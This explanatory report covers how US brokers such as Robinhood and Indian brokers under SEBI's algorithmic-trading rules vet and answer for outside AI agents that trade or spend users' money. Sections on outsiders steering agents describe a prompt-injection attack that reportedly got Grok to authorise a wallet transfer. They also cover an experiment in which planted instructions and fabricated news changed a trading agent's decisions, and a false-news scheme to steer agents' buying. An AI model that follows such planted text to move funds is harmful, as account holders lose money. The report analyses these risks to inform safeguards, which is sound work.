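# How brokers, marketplaces and app stores vet third-party agents that act with users' money, and what they are liable for

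## What does it mean for an outside agent to trade or spend a user's money?

A third-party agent is software, made by someone other than the user or the user's broker, bank or app store, that decides on trades or payments and carries them out with the user's money. Retail traders have bought such programs, known as trading robots, for years. AI assistants that place orders are newer. In 2026 Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all opened some form of AI trading to ordinary customers, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, The Information reported, a small number beside its 27.7 million customers. In copy trading, a platform automatically repeats another trader's orders in the customer's account, so the customer also leaves the decisions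 to someone else.

Intermediaries are the firms that list an agent, connect it to a user's account or execute its orders. They vet agents by checking the agent or its maker before or after letting it in, and some do much more of this than others. Following one order shows where they could step in.

### One order, start to finish

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US online broker, includes a sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. To set this up, a user picks an AI agent, say Anthropic's Claude, pastes an address from Robinhood into Claude's settings and signs in to the broker. Robinhood then asks the user to open a separate account that holds only the money the agent may use. The user moves $500 into it and types the instruction.

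The address belongs to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI models use outside tools and services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom links that developers had to write for every data source. An MCP service that a user attaches to an AI assistant is called a connector. MCP builds on an older idea, the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends instructions to another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an API as a specification under which a program that sends information in a set form gets information back in a set form.

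The language model inside the agent produces only text, which the app turns into action. Desai and Riedl explain that the app puts a hidden list of available tools, with the format each requires, in front of the user's words. When the model writes something in that format, the app intercepts it, makes the call and returns the result to the model. The tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include separate ones for fetching prices, simulating an order and returning warnings, placing an order, and cancelling it. So on the day the stock drops 2.3%, the agent fetches the price, may simulate the order, and calls the tool that places it. If the user has told it to act without asking, no person looks at the order first. Robinhood rejects the order or routes it to an exchange or another trading venue, and the user's phone shows a notification.

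The firms along this chain see different information. In Claude's case, one company makes both the agent and the model, but often a small firm builds its agent on a large laboratory's model. The agent's maker and the model's developer can see the instruction, whatever the agent read before it acted, and much of the user's finances. The agent can trade only in the dedicated account, but it can read balances, positions, order history and account numbers for all the user's Robinhood accounts. Either company could stop the order by making the agent refuse or by closing the user's access.

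The operator of a store, meaning a catalogue of agents or connectors, sees what developers submit for listing. It can delist a product, though installed copies may keep working. No store was involved in this order, because the user pasted in the connector's address. Anthropic labels such connectors "Custom" and tells users that it has not reviewed them.

The broker sees the account, the order and a little about the program that sent it. In the July 2026 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries the name of the client program, but the client fills in that name itself. When it launched agent accounts in May, Robinhood (2026) told customers that its support staff can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did, but it did not explain how it obtains instructions typed into another company's app. The broker is the last firm that can refuse the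 order before it reaches the market. The exchange can reject a faulty order or halt trading in the stock, but it ordinarily receives the order from a broker and nothing about the instruction behind it.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In computer science, an agent is roughly software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to carry out a user's instructions. *Agent and Principal*, from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, defines a legal agent as a person who performs services for another, the principal, under an agreement and subject to the principal's control. According to Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, an organisation can also be an agent, but a machine or computer program cannot.

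No set of instructions covers every decision, and the difference between a human agent and a software agent matters most for the decisions left out. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss wants a document in a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and who picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The legal test is whether the assistant could reasonably have believed that the boss consented to the expense. The assistant also owes the boss loyalty and care, and may have to pay damages for breaching those duties. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to such a relationship and is not deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

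Congress did once use the word for software. The U.S. Code, in a statute of 2000 on electronic records and contracts, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to one "without review or action by an individual at the time". That fits the stock order above very well. But the definition puts no duties on the program. If the $100 purchase turns out to be a blunder, the user has no disloyal or careless legal agent in the software to sue, only the people and firms around it. (One of those firms may well be a legal agent: a broker usually is when it executes a customer's order.)

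### Four points of control

An intermediary can first decide whether to admit the agent's developer. It can check whether the developer exists under the name it gives, whether it holds any licence it needs, and whether anyone else has already expelled it.

A store can check a product before deciding whether to admit it, and the depth of that check can vary within one store. In Anthropic's directory of connectors, a connector that passes an automatic scan for compliance with Anthropic's policies is normally listed under the label "Community". Anthropic picks some of these for closer review, in which staff run a functional test of each tool, and marks them "Verified". It warns that this review is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

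A third possibility is to limit which accounts the agent can read, which it can trade in, and whether it can move money out. Users set some of these limits themselves. Anthropic lets them block individual tools within a connector and advises them to grant standing permission only to servers they trust. For shopping, Robinhood connects the agent to a separate virtual card with a spending limit that the customer sets, and does not give it the main card number.

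Finally, the broker or card issuer can check each order or payment as it arrives. Order-level controls such as size caps, approvals and a stop switch work the same way whether a person, a traditional trading bot or a language model produced the order.

Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent can do nothing online without the cooperation of the system on the other side, and that APIs therefore constrain agents better than the law constrains people. This seems right for orders that break a rule in the broker's system, but an order for the wrong stock breaks no such rule if it is correctly formatted and within the user's balance. They also note that an older program has a bounded set of responses, so a reviewer could in principle find the fault in it, while a language model's output has no such bound. This weakens any vetting done before the agent starts work, and makes the limits on its connection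 and its orders more important.

### Five harms

The first risk is theft, in which the software, or someone who gets hold of its credentials, takes the user's passwords or funds. Malicious skills are one example. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an AI agent a new ability.

Some sellers lie about what their product does. They usually show a backtest, a simulation of a trading strategy on past prices. Backtests are a normal research tool, but a seller can run a hundred and show only the best one. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, recently flagged 20 unauthorised platforms amid concern about fraudsters who exploit excitement over AI, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*.

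A bad strategy is a separate problem, in which the seller is honest and the software works as described but still loses money. It can be hard to distinguish from fraud, because a flattering backtest may come from either fraud or self-deception.

An error means the agent does something the user did not ask for. Manipulation means an outsider changes what the agent does, usually through what it reads. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent reads and the agent follows them.

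| Harm | Admitting the maker | Admitting the product | Limiting the connection | Checking each order or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials or funds | Keeps out known offenders; leaves someone to pursue | Can find hostile code, until the next update | Strong, if the agent cannot withdraw money | Can flag an odd payment |
| Seller's false claims | Can expose missing licences or a bad record | Can test the advertised results | Caps the loss | Little use |
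| Bad strategy | Little use | Weak: past results may not repeat | Caps the loss | Little use: each order looks normal |
| Error by the agent | Little use | Testing finds some errors | Caps the loss | Strong against outsized orders |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Little use | Testing finds some weaknesses | Caps the loss | Catches outsized orders, misses plausible ones |

These entries are judgements about what each check could do if done well. Evidence is needed to tell whether intermediaries do the checks well.

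### The $250,000 tip

The best-known error so far happened on 22 February 2026, when an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde reportedly sent a stranger $250,000 instead of a small tip. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the bot and given it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. He described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

By that account, strangers had created a crypto token in the bot's name and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The bot began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The bot's files survived, but the record of what the wallet already held was lost. When a user asked for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus,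 the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all.

The transfer is well established. HodlFM reported a transaction record that shows 52.4 million tokens leaving the wallet at 4:32 pm UTC. The dollar value is much less certain. The "quarter million" figure comes from the bot's own post, which ForkLog quoted, while HodlFM put the market value at $441,788 and Pash at about $450,000. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient got only around $40,000 for the tokens, probably because there were too few buyers.

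The account of what caused the transfer comes largely from Pash. Finance Magnates reported instead that the bot should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash's version seems likelier, because a misplaced decimal would have had to match the wallet's entire holding by chance. Pash also wrote that the publicity drove trading, that the fees went back to the bot, and that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. This gain doesn't prove that the transfer was a stunt, but it is a reason to want to see the logs.

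No store or broker was involved. Pash was both the bot's maker and its user, so any check on the maker or the product would have been Pash checking himself. The only limit was on the connection, a wallet in which Pash had put $50,000. It failed because anyone can pay into a crypto wallet, and the strangers' gift raised the amount at risk to several times what he had put in. A dedicated account caps the loss at its balance, which helps only as long as the user controls the balance. A limit of, say, $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment regardless of what the bot's memory contained.

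### When outsiders steer the agent

Pash ruled out prompt injection, but in May 2026 an attacker used it to empty a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's AI assistant. A coded message got Grok to authorise a transfer of about $150,000 in tokens, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), puts the amount at $150,000 to $200,000. The founder of Bankr, the service behind the wallet, said that about 80% of the money was returned and that xAI had no administrator on the wallet, which Grok's X account controlled entirely. The only limits that could have helped were therefore those on the connection and on each payment.

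Fabricated news may be a bigger problem for trading agents than instructions planted in the text they read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested both on an AI agent that made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Planted instructions changed its decision 14% of the time, and fabricated news did so 62% of the time. These figures count any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not it lost money. The agent was simple, with about 130 lines of code around a small model. Larger models resisted some kinds of false content but still traded on invented facts.

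This is hard for any check in the table to catch. An agent that sells on a false report of an arrest is following its instructions to act on news, and the broker receives an ordinary sell order from the right account. An order cap would at least reduce the damage, since each injection in the experiment led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Wang and Saxena worry more that thousands of agents read the same feeds and react alike. One false post could then move many portfolios at once, and a broker that checks orders one customer at a time would have no reason to refuse any of them.

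## What do brokers check before an outside AI agent can trade?

Robinhood checks the customer and the order, but not the agent that places it. On 27 May 2026 it became one of the first major US brokers to let customers connect outside AI agents, with one product for trading and another for card purchases. It is a useful case because it has published the controls it built and a list of things it does not do.

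### Connecting

Robinhood requires a customer to have an individual investing account in good standing before opening one for an agent, and to finish the setup on a desktop computer. It gives instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Grok, but says any other AI platform that supports MCP can use the same address. A hobbyist can therefore connect a homemade agent that supports MCP in the same way as someone who uses Claude. Robinhood describes no application for the agent's maker and no test of the agent, and its controls begin with limits on the connection.

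The first of those limits is on the tools an agent can call. Robinhood initially listed ten, none of which could move money out of the account. This is probably the best protection in the design, since it works even if the agent is malicious or an attacker has taken it over. Robinhood has kept some restrictions of this kind as it has added products. Agents could trade only stocks at launch, then options by July, and crypto later. According to Finder, they still cannot transfer, stake or lend crypto, or place multi-leg options orders, which combine several options contracts and can in some cases lose more than the customer put in.

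An attacker could still make money without withdrawing any from users' accounts. Someone who owns a thinly traded stock could publish false good news about it, wait for agents to bid up the price, and sell to them. The agents would be using only permissions their owners had granted.

### While the agent trades

The customer gets a notification for every trade and an activity feed in the app with a running profit and loss. Both help the customer notice a pattern of bad trades, but only after those trades have happened, and a customer who is asleep or in a meeting finds out even later.

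Robinhood said in May that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", so at launch previews depended on the agent. It describes no rule requiring agents to simulate an order before placing it.

Some makers of outside agents add their own safeguards. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the instructions for one such project, explains that live trading stays off unless whoever runs the server turns it on. Under the default settings, a "live" run does everything except send the orders. The project also advises users to begin in a review-only mode. The default is sensible, but it is the maker's choice, and another maker could ship an agent with live trading on by default that the customer could connect to the same Robinhood address.

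The customer can disconnect an agent at any time with one tap. That stops new instructions but probably doesn't affect orders already placed. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which set the terms for employees testing a later agent inside the Robinhood app, disabling the agent would not cancel or reverse any order Robinhood had already received. The same presumably applies to outside agents, because an order that has reached the broker no longer depends on the connection. The customer also keeps whatever the agent bought.

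### The shopping card

Robinhood lets a trading agent read all the customer's accounts there, but a shopping agent can see only the virtual credit card, including its number, settings and past purchases.

Robinhood sets stricter spending rules for its agentic credit card than it did for agentic trading at launch. According to its help page *Agentic Credit Card*, customers must either approve each purchase in the banking app or turn approvals off and set a monthly limit. When agentic trading launched, customers could let an agent trade without asking, and the only limit was the account balance.

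The agent finds the product, reaches the checkout by itself, gets the card number from Robinhood and enters it on the merchant's site. If the merchant is a fake shop, the thieves have a working card number, but the monthly limit caps what they can spend and the customer can delete the card. The limit does not help much against a mistake, because an agent with $500 to spend can spend all of it on the wrong flight. Robinhood tells customers that they are solely responsible for purchases made on their instructions.

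### Leaving the agent unexamined

Robinhood states in its launch terms that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". It adds that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders.

The word "monitor" is odd in that list because Robinhood counts how often agents use its tools, shows their trades in a live feed, and says its support staff can look at what a customer asked for and what the agent did. Robinhood most likely means that it watches the account but does not see what happens inside the agent. Roberts (2026) reported a similar position on advice in Fortune's coverage of a later version of the product.

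According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, the company says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. A court or regulator might not accept this.

There is a reasonable case for capping the money in the account instead of reviewing each agent. A review goes out of date whenever the agent's maker changes the model or the instructions, and Robinhood cannot be sure which program is connecting, because the program supplies its own name. The cap still applies if the agent changes or gives a false name. Robinhood can also admit thousands of agents without employing anyone to test them.

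The approach also suits Robinhood commercially. It charges no commission on stocks and earns money when it sends customers' orders to trading firms, so it gains if agents add to overall trading, as The Information pointed out. Customers or outside AI providers pay to run the models. A review process would cost money and turn some customers away.

Robinhood will connect an outside agent on the same terms whether it is honest, badly written or fraudulent. Customers can't find out from the broker which kind they are using, and they bear any resulting losses. India, by contrast, requires brokers to vet outside algorithms.

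### Approvals on by default

At first, the setup was difficult enough to screen out some users. Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, told investors that the launch product was for developers and people already comfortable with AI and was "not in the app," according to Barchart's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading*.

That changed on 29 September 2026, when Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers create inside its app without linking anything. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a model from OpenAI or another lab. During setup, the app shows a trade-approval setting, which is on by default. Roberts reported that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

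In late September, Robinhood moved from approval "when appropriate" to approval by default for the agents inside its app. Finder found that the default does not cover outside agents. Approvals for those agents were still rolling out and some customers did not have them, so the agents Robinhood knows least about had weaker protection. A quick reader could easily miss this, because the product page that now advertises default approvals also invites customers to connect outside agents.

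Robinhood does some vetting for Robinhood Agents, which are not quite third-party agents because Robinhood supplies the interface, the tools and the link to the account, while a laboratory supplies the model. Robinhood chooses the models, and it chose the 11 companies whose data and tools customers can add through Agent Apps. In the employee test, staff could install only add-on packs that Robinhood had approved, although Robinhood told them that it did not independently verify the packs' content. Its contract with Anthropic, which supplied the model for the test, barred Anthropic from training on the testers' data. Robinhood has no comparable control over an outside agent that a customer connects.

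Even so, the product page for Robinhood Agents carries the same disclaimer about not controlling or auditing agents, which is hard to reconcile with Robinhood having assembled the product itself. Approval of a supplier is also little evidence that the data are true. One of the Agent Apps tracks stories about stocks on social media, and in Wang and Saxena's experiment, fabricated news changed the agent's decisions most often.

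Uptake has grown quickly from a small base:

| Date (2026) | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 agent accounts | The Information |
| 29 September | More than 150,000 customers with agent accounts | Robinhood |
| After September | About 200,000 customers and over $1.6 billion traded | Finder, citing Robinhood |

The latest figure is still less than 1% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. Customers in that group have averaged about $8,000 of trades each since May, counting purchases and sales, though many of their accounts are probably idle. In July a Robinhood executive told The Information that some people seemed to use agents mainly for research, while others had agents compete to see which did better.

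Robinhood also says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described these uses as transactions, but most are surely not trades, since a price check counts as a use and the figure comes to about 200 per customer per day.

### A $2,000 account beside a $50,000 portfolio

Suppose a customer keeps $50,000 in an ordinary Robinhood account and puts $2,000 in a separate account for an agent. The customer also limits each trade to $200, where that setting is available, and gives the agent a virtual card with a $300 monthly limit.

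| Control | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account | Trading losses, at $2,000 if the agent cannot borrow | Later top-ups; the agent's view of the $50,000 |
| No tool for withdrawals | Direct theft of the $2,000 | Purchases that enrich someone else |
| $200 limit per trade | Damage from one bad order | Ten bad orders in a row |
| Trade approvals | Orders the customer would recognise as wrong | Plausible orders; approvals given without reading |
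| Notifications and feed | Nothing directly, but they shorten the time to a response | Losses before the customer looks |
| Disconnection | New orders | Orders already sent; shares already bought |
| Virtual card | Card spending, at $300 a month | What the agent buys, and from whom |

The dedicated account provides most of the protection. If the agent buys only with the cash in the account, its trades can lose at most $2,000, a little under 4% of the customer's $52,000. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, each injection led the agent to commit about 80% of its buying power, or $1,600 here. The order limit would cut the first such order to $200, and the customer might see the notification before the agent sent many more.

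Losses can exceed the cap if the agent can borrow. The employee test terms allowed for agent accounts that trade on margin, meaning with money borrowed from the broker, and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment. If the agent borrowed $2,000 on top of the customer's $2,000 and put it all into a stock that fell 60% overnight, the loss would be $2,400. The customer would lose the full $2,000 and owe the broker $400. Anyone relying on the cap should check that the agent's account cannot borrow.

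Slow losses are harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an agent buys and sells the full balance of a $2,000 account once a day, starting with ten $200 orders each way, and loses 0.5% of the balance each day to the gap between buying and selling prices. The loss is $10 on the first day. After 250 trading days, about $570 remains, even if the agent's choice of stocks is no worse than chance. No order breaks a limit or looks wrong to a customer who approves each one.

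The agent can't trade the $50,000, but it can still see information about it. The maker of a dishonest agent could learn the customer's account numbers, holdings and recent trades. A caller with those details could pose as Robinhood support staff and persuade the customer to move the money. The agent's bad advice could also do harm. If it analyses the main portfolio and recommends selling half of it, the customer may do so by hand, and none of the controls in the table applies. A customer who wants an agent only to trade would be better off if the broker let them hide their other accounts, as Robinhood already does with the card.

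### Other brokers

Other firms, like Robinhood, appear to admit agents they have not examined. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as firms that let customers connect their own agents through MCP, and Finder also lists Webull. Finder says Public keeps its AI inside its own app, so Public may offer both built-in AI and connections for outside agents. Neither Roberts nor Finder reports that any of these firms reviews an outside agent's maker, but that is weak evidence that none does.

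The products an agent can trade matter as much as how it connects. Finder notes that Webull lets agents trade futures, which Robinhood does not yet allow. Robinhood said at launch that it planned to add them. A futures trader puts down only a fraction of a contract's value, so a dedicated account no longer guarantees that losses will stay within its balance. If $2,000 supports a $20,000 contract, a 12% move in the wrong direction loses $2,400.

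According to Finder, SoFi's Composer tool instead carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. The customer examines the rules once, before any money moves, and the software has no discretion afterwards, so an invented headline can't affect its trades unless the rules tell it to trade on headlines. Composer will still carry out a bad strategy if the customer approves it.

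## What happens when a regulator makes brokers answer for outside algorithms?

India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has made brokers responsible for the outside algorithms they connect to customers' accounts. It set out the rules on 4 February 2025 in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, and they have applied to every stockbroker in the country since 1 April 2026.

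SEBI counts any order generated by automated logic as algorithmic. The National Stock Exchange (NSE), one of India's main exchanges, goes further in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* and treats every order that a customer sends through a broker's API as algorithmic, whatever produced it. An AI agent that placed orders that way would fall under the rules, although SEBI probably had simpler programs in mind.

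### Why SEBI stepped in

India has had guidelines on algorithmic trading since 2012, and brokers needed an exchange's permission before offering it to customers. Some offered it without asking, according to Zee Business' *Tighter norms coming for algorithmic strategy providers and brokers*. Meanwhile, brokers had opened APIs to ordinary customers, and companies sold strategies that connected to them.

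SEBI published a discussion paper on the practice in December 2021. By June 2023 it was worried that people could use unregulated algorithms to manipulate the market and that sellers were luring customers by guaranteeing high returns. Zee Business reported that customers who lost money had no official way to complain because SEBI did not regulate the sellers.

SEBI left the sellers unregulated rather than licensing them, and put the duty on brokers, which it already supervises and which can lose their licences.

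The industry took longer than SEBI planned, partly because the detailed rules were late. SEBI wanted standards by 1 April 2025, and NSE released them on 5 May. The exchanges' operating instructions came on 22 July, ten days before the scheme was due to start, and NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) revised the tables of order codes two days later. SEBI (2025) then moved the start from 1 August to 1 October. After more changes in late September, SEBI let brokers begin if they were ready and gave the others until April 2026. Brokers who missed the interim deadlines could not take on new customers for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026.

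### The provider works for the broker

Under SEBI's central rule, a company (an "algo provider") that supplies algorithms through a broker's API is the broker's legal agent, and the broker is the principal.

SEBI treats the provider as the broker's legal agent, which may seem odd because the customer picks the provider and usually pays it. But a principal ordinarily answers for what its legal agent does within the agent's authority, so the broker can't disclaim responsibility on the ground that the customer brought the provider in. Robinhood's launch terms in the US, by contrast, leave all the risk with the customer. SEBI also avoids the problem that software cannot be a legal agent, because it gives that role to the company behind the software.

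SEBI makes the broker solely responsible for handling complaints about algorithmic trading, but this does not guarantee compensation. Its circular does not require a broker to repay a customer whose strategy simply lost money. A customer whose provider stole from the account, or whose algorithm bought a hundred times too many shares, would probably have a much stronger claim.

Brokers have some reason to be lenient with algorithm providers. SEBI lets brokers and providers share the customer's subscription fees and trading commissions, as long as they disclose all the charges to the customer. It tells brokers to make sure that this creates no conflict of interest, but a broker already has a conflict if it earns more when an algorithm trades more.

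### From application to order

Suppose a small company wants to sell an algorithm that buys bank shares after a sharp fall.

The company first applies to an exchange for approval, which Indian regulators call empanelment. NSE looks at the company's background, infrastructure and systems, among other things. The check is weak on past incidents, because the company must declare any cyber or serious technical incident from the previous three years, but it does so on its own letterhead and no auditor has to confirm it. Any broker that wants to offer the algorithm must then do its own check of the company.

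The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm, and the exchanges must test them in simulation. The exchange gives each algorithm an identifier. According to Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, the provider may use that identifier at several brokers. The broker must seek approval again for any change to the algorithm.

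The algorithm then runs on the broker's servers, and its orders must start there. This makes the approval more reliable, because the company cannot quietly swap the code on its own machine. The developer of a connector in Anthropic's directory, by contrast, can change its tools after the review.

Customers who sign up must pass two-factor authentication. The provider connects through OAuth, which lets an outside program use an account without the password, and the broker ends all API sessions every day. These measures protect against stolen credentials, regardless of how good the algorithm is.

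When the shares fall, the order goes to the exchange tagged with the algorithm's identifier. According to its page on trading rules, NSE fines brokers ₹10,000 (about $110) a day for untagged algorithmic orders and rejects orders with certain invalid codes. It also refuses algorithmic market orders, which buy or sell at whatever price is available. The algorithm has to name a price, which limits the cost of an error in a thinly traded stock.

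The identifier is the most useful part of the design. Under MCP, an agent's program supplies its own name, which the broker has to accept on trust. An Indian exchange can see which algorithm sent an order and use a kill switch to stop all orders from that algorithm while the customers' other orders go through. It could also notice that 3,000 sell orders in the same minute came from one product, which a broker checking its customers one at a time might miss. It would have more trouble with the case that worries Wang and Saxena, where agents from many different makers react to the same false post, because those orders would carry different identifiers.

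### White boxes and black boxes

SEBI classes an algorithm as white-box if its logic is disclosed and the customer could reproduce it, as with "Buy 10 shares if the price closes above its 50-day average." It puts execution algorithms in the same group. An algorithm is black-box if the customer doesn't know its logic and can't reproduce it.

Providers of black-box algorithms must also register with SEBI as research analysts, the category for people who publish investment research, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the changed version as a new algorithm and write a new report.

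This makes it harder to sell a secret strategy on a flattering backtest alone, because someone registered must explain in writing why it should work. But under the circular the provider only confirms to the exchange that the report exists, and even a detailed report can be wrong. The white-box rules also leave a gap, because a customer can read a strategy in full and not realize that it loses money.

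NSE's rules would not allow a marketplace that lists hundreds of secret strategies by other people. A research analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm must first become an approved provider, and a provider cannot host black boxes from several outside analysts.

### Ten orders a second

Customers who write their own algorithms need to register one only if it sends more than ten orders a second. This threshold applies separately to each exchange. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, says in *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular* (2025) that it also applies separately to each market segment, and that a provider's algorithm needs registration at any speed.

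Below the threshold, the customer's broker still marks the orders as algorithmic, and it must reject any that exceed the limit. Customers may share their program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. They run it on their own computer and must connect from a fixed internet address (a static IP address) that the broker has on file.

| | Provider's white box | Provider's black box | Customer's own, up to 10 orders a second | Customer's own, above 10 |
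|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange approves the maker | Yes | Yes, and the maker registers as a research analyst | No | No |
| Exchange registers the algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where it runs | Broker's server | Broker's server | Customer's end | Customer's end |
| If the logic changes | New approval | New registration and research report | Nothing | New approval |

The threshold measures order speed, which matters mainly to the exchange. Ten orders a second is 36,000 an hour, enough to strain systems or distort trading in a small stock. The threshold has almost nothing to do with how much a customer can lose, since a program that places one order a day for the customer's entire savings stays far below it.

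NSE states in its FAQ that customers who program their own algorithms are responsible for the profit and loss, because the logic is their own. That gives brokers and providers a reason to move people into this category, and some may have done so. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NSE warned brokers and providers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy", the label for these customers, in order to give them static-IP access.

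Customers classed as tech-savvy must sign an undertaking that they qualify and that they give up the exchange's complaint process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A customer who is wrongly classed this way, and is really running a vendor's product, would give up that process without gaining any control over the code.

The fine for failing to obtain the undertaking is small. A broker may pay ₹5,000 per customer, up to a total of ₹100,000 (about $1,100), so a broker with 500 such customers would pay ₹200 for each. As Business Standard describes it, the fine is also for missing paperwork, so a broker could avoid it by getting unqualified customers to sign. The label "client-generated" was never very clear either. *Understanding NSE's Guidelines for Client-Generated Algos*, which another broker, Flattrade, wrote after the standards came out, included programs that customers had obtained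 "through third-party developers", whereas SEBI's circular covers only those that customers develop themselves.

### Results so far

NSE granted provisional approval to at least ten algorithm providers between late November 2025 and the end of July 2026, beginning with AlgoBulls in NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025). It approved seven for white-box algorithms only, Modern Algos and Stockwiz for both white-box and black-box algorithms, and Stratzy for black-box algorithms only. This fits the rules, which require a registration and research reports for black boxes but not for white boxes, though ten firms are too few to show much.

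Brokers may also have become more selective. Strykex claims in a blog post that they began to vet vendors properly and that products that could not meet the standard disappeared from their lists. This is plausible, because a broker that answers for its vendors has reason to keep fewer of them, but one company's blog post is weak evidence that it happened.

None of this measures harm. NSE's page on providers lists the approval criteria and approved firms but gives no figures for complaints or losses. Better evidence would be complaints and losses per customer before and after April 2026, with separate figures for providers' algorithms and customers' own. The separate figures matter because the scheme would look more successful than it was if complaints about providers fell while mislabelled customers lost their complaint route.

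### Cost, concentration and lost access

Customers who write their own algorithms may have to pay extra for a static IP address, though a family can share one. Customers who use an approved provider don't need their own address, because their orders come from the broker's server. The charge takes a bigger share of a small account, so it falls most heavily on hobbyist coders with little invested, arguably the people the scheme had least reason to burden.

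Traders on a forum run by Zerodha also complained about reliability. In *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Framework*, one asked what happens to open positions if the registered internet line fails. Another answered that customers could register two addresses and could always close positions by hand. That seems adequate for someone at a screen, but less so for people who automated their trading to avoid having to be there. A third contributor welcomed the regulation but objected to how often the rules changed, a fair objection given the timetable.

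Providers have to get approval and move their code to the broker. A commenter on Zerodha's explainer, who claimed to have over 500 active customers at the broker, wrote that their company had tried to get guidance from Zerodha on hosting its code there. Providers also have to trust the broker not to copy a valuable strategy. SEBI told the exchanges to address this with non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions, but the broker's staff still control the machines that run the code.

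Fixed costs favour large firms. Metropolitan Stock Exchange, a smaller exchange, charges software vendors ₹1 million (about $11,000) once and ₹250,000 a year for each market segment (*Master Circular*, 2025). The entry fee comes to ₹20,000 per customer for a vendor with 50 customers and ₹200 for one with 5,000. These fees come from the exchange's general rules for software vendors, not the retail scheme, so they only give an idea of the scale.

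The exchange granted ten new approvals in eight months, some to firms in Coimbatore, Indore and Jodhpur, which suggests that it is not approving only a few Mumbai incumbents. But an approved provider still needs a broker to take it on, and a broker that is responsible for the provider's algorithms may prefer a few well-known vendors to many obscure ones. That could make customers safer but raise the prices they pay.

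### An agent that rewrites its strategy every day

If a company offered Indian customers an AI agent that reads the news each morning and decides how to trade, the agent would almost certainly be a black box. Even if the company published the agent's instructions, customers couldn't use them to reproduce its trades, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

The company would have to register as a research analyst, and someone would have to decide what counts as the agent's "logic". If it is the day's strategy, every change would require a new registration and research report, or about 250 of each a year. SEBI asks exchanges to fast-track certain types of algorithm, such as execution algorithms, and to process others at normal speed. Even if approval took only one day, the agent would always be trading on day-old information.

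The logic could instead mean the model, its standing instructions and its tools, which the company would register once, then again whenever it changed any of them. This is workable, but approval would provide much less assurance, since a language model may respond to a new headline in a way that no test revealed. If the company built on a laboratory's model, it might have to re-register whenever the laboratory updated it. Re-registration would also miss failures that involve no change in logic, such as when Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a crash wiped its record of what it owned.

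A rule that strategies must run on the broker's servers would be another obstacle, because an agent that sends each decision to an AI lab's computers seems to break that rule. A model that anyone can download could run on the broker's servers, but the broker would have to pay for the hardware.

A company could avoid most of this by using AI only to write the strategy. The model drafts a fixed rule, the customer reads it, and the exchange registers it as a white box. SoFi's Composer works similarly, but without the registration. The drawback is that the agent no longer reacts to the day's news.

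The rules are much looser for an agent that a customer builds alone. It needs no registration below ten orders a second, so it can change its strategy every hour. Agents whose makers the exchange has examined therefore face stricter checks than agents that only their owners have examined. This made sense when writing a trading program took skill, which screened out people who didn't understand what they were running. A customer can now describe a strategy to an AI assistant and get working code in minutes. The circular requires the customer to have developed the algorithm "using programming knowledge", and SEBI did not have to decide whether this counts when it wrote those words.

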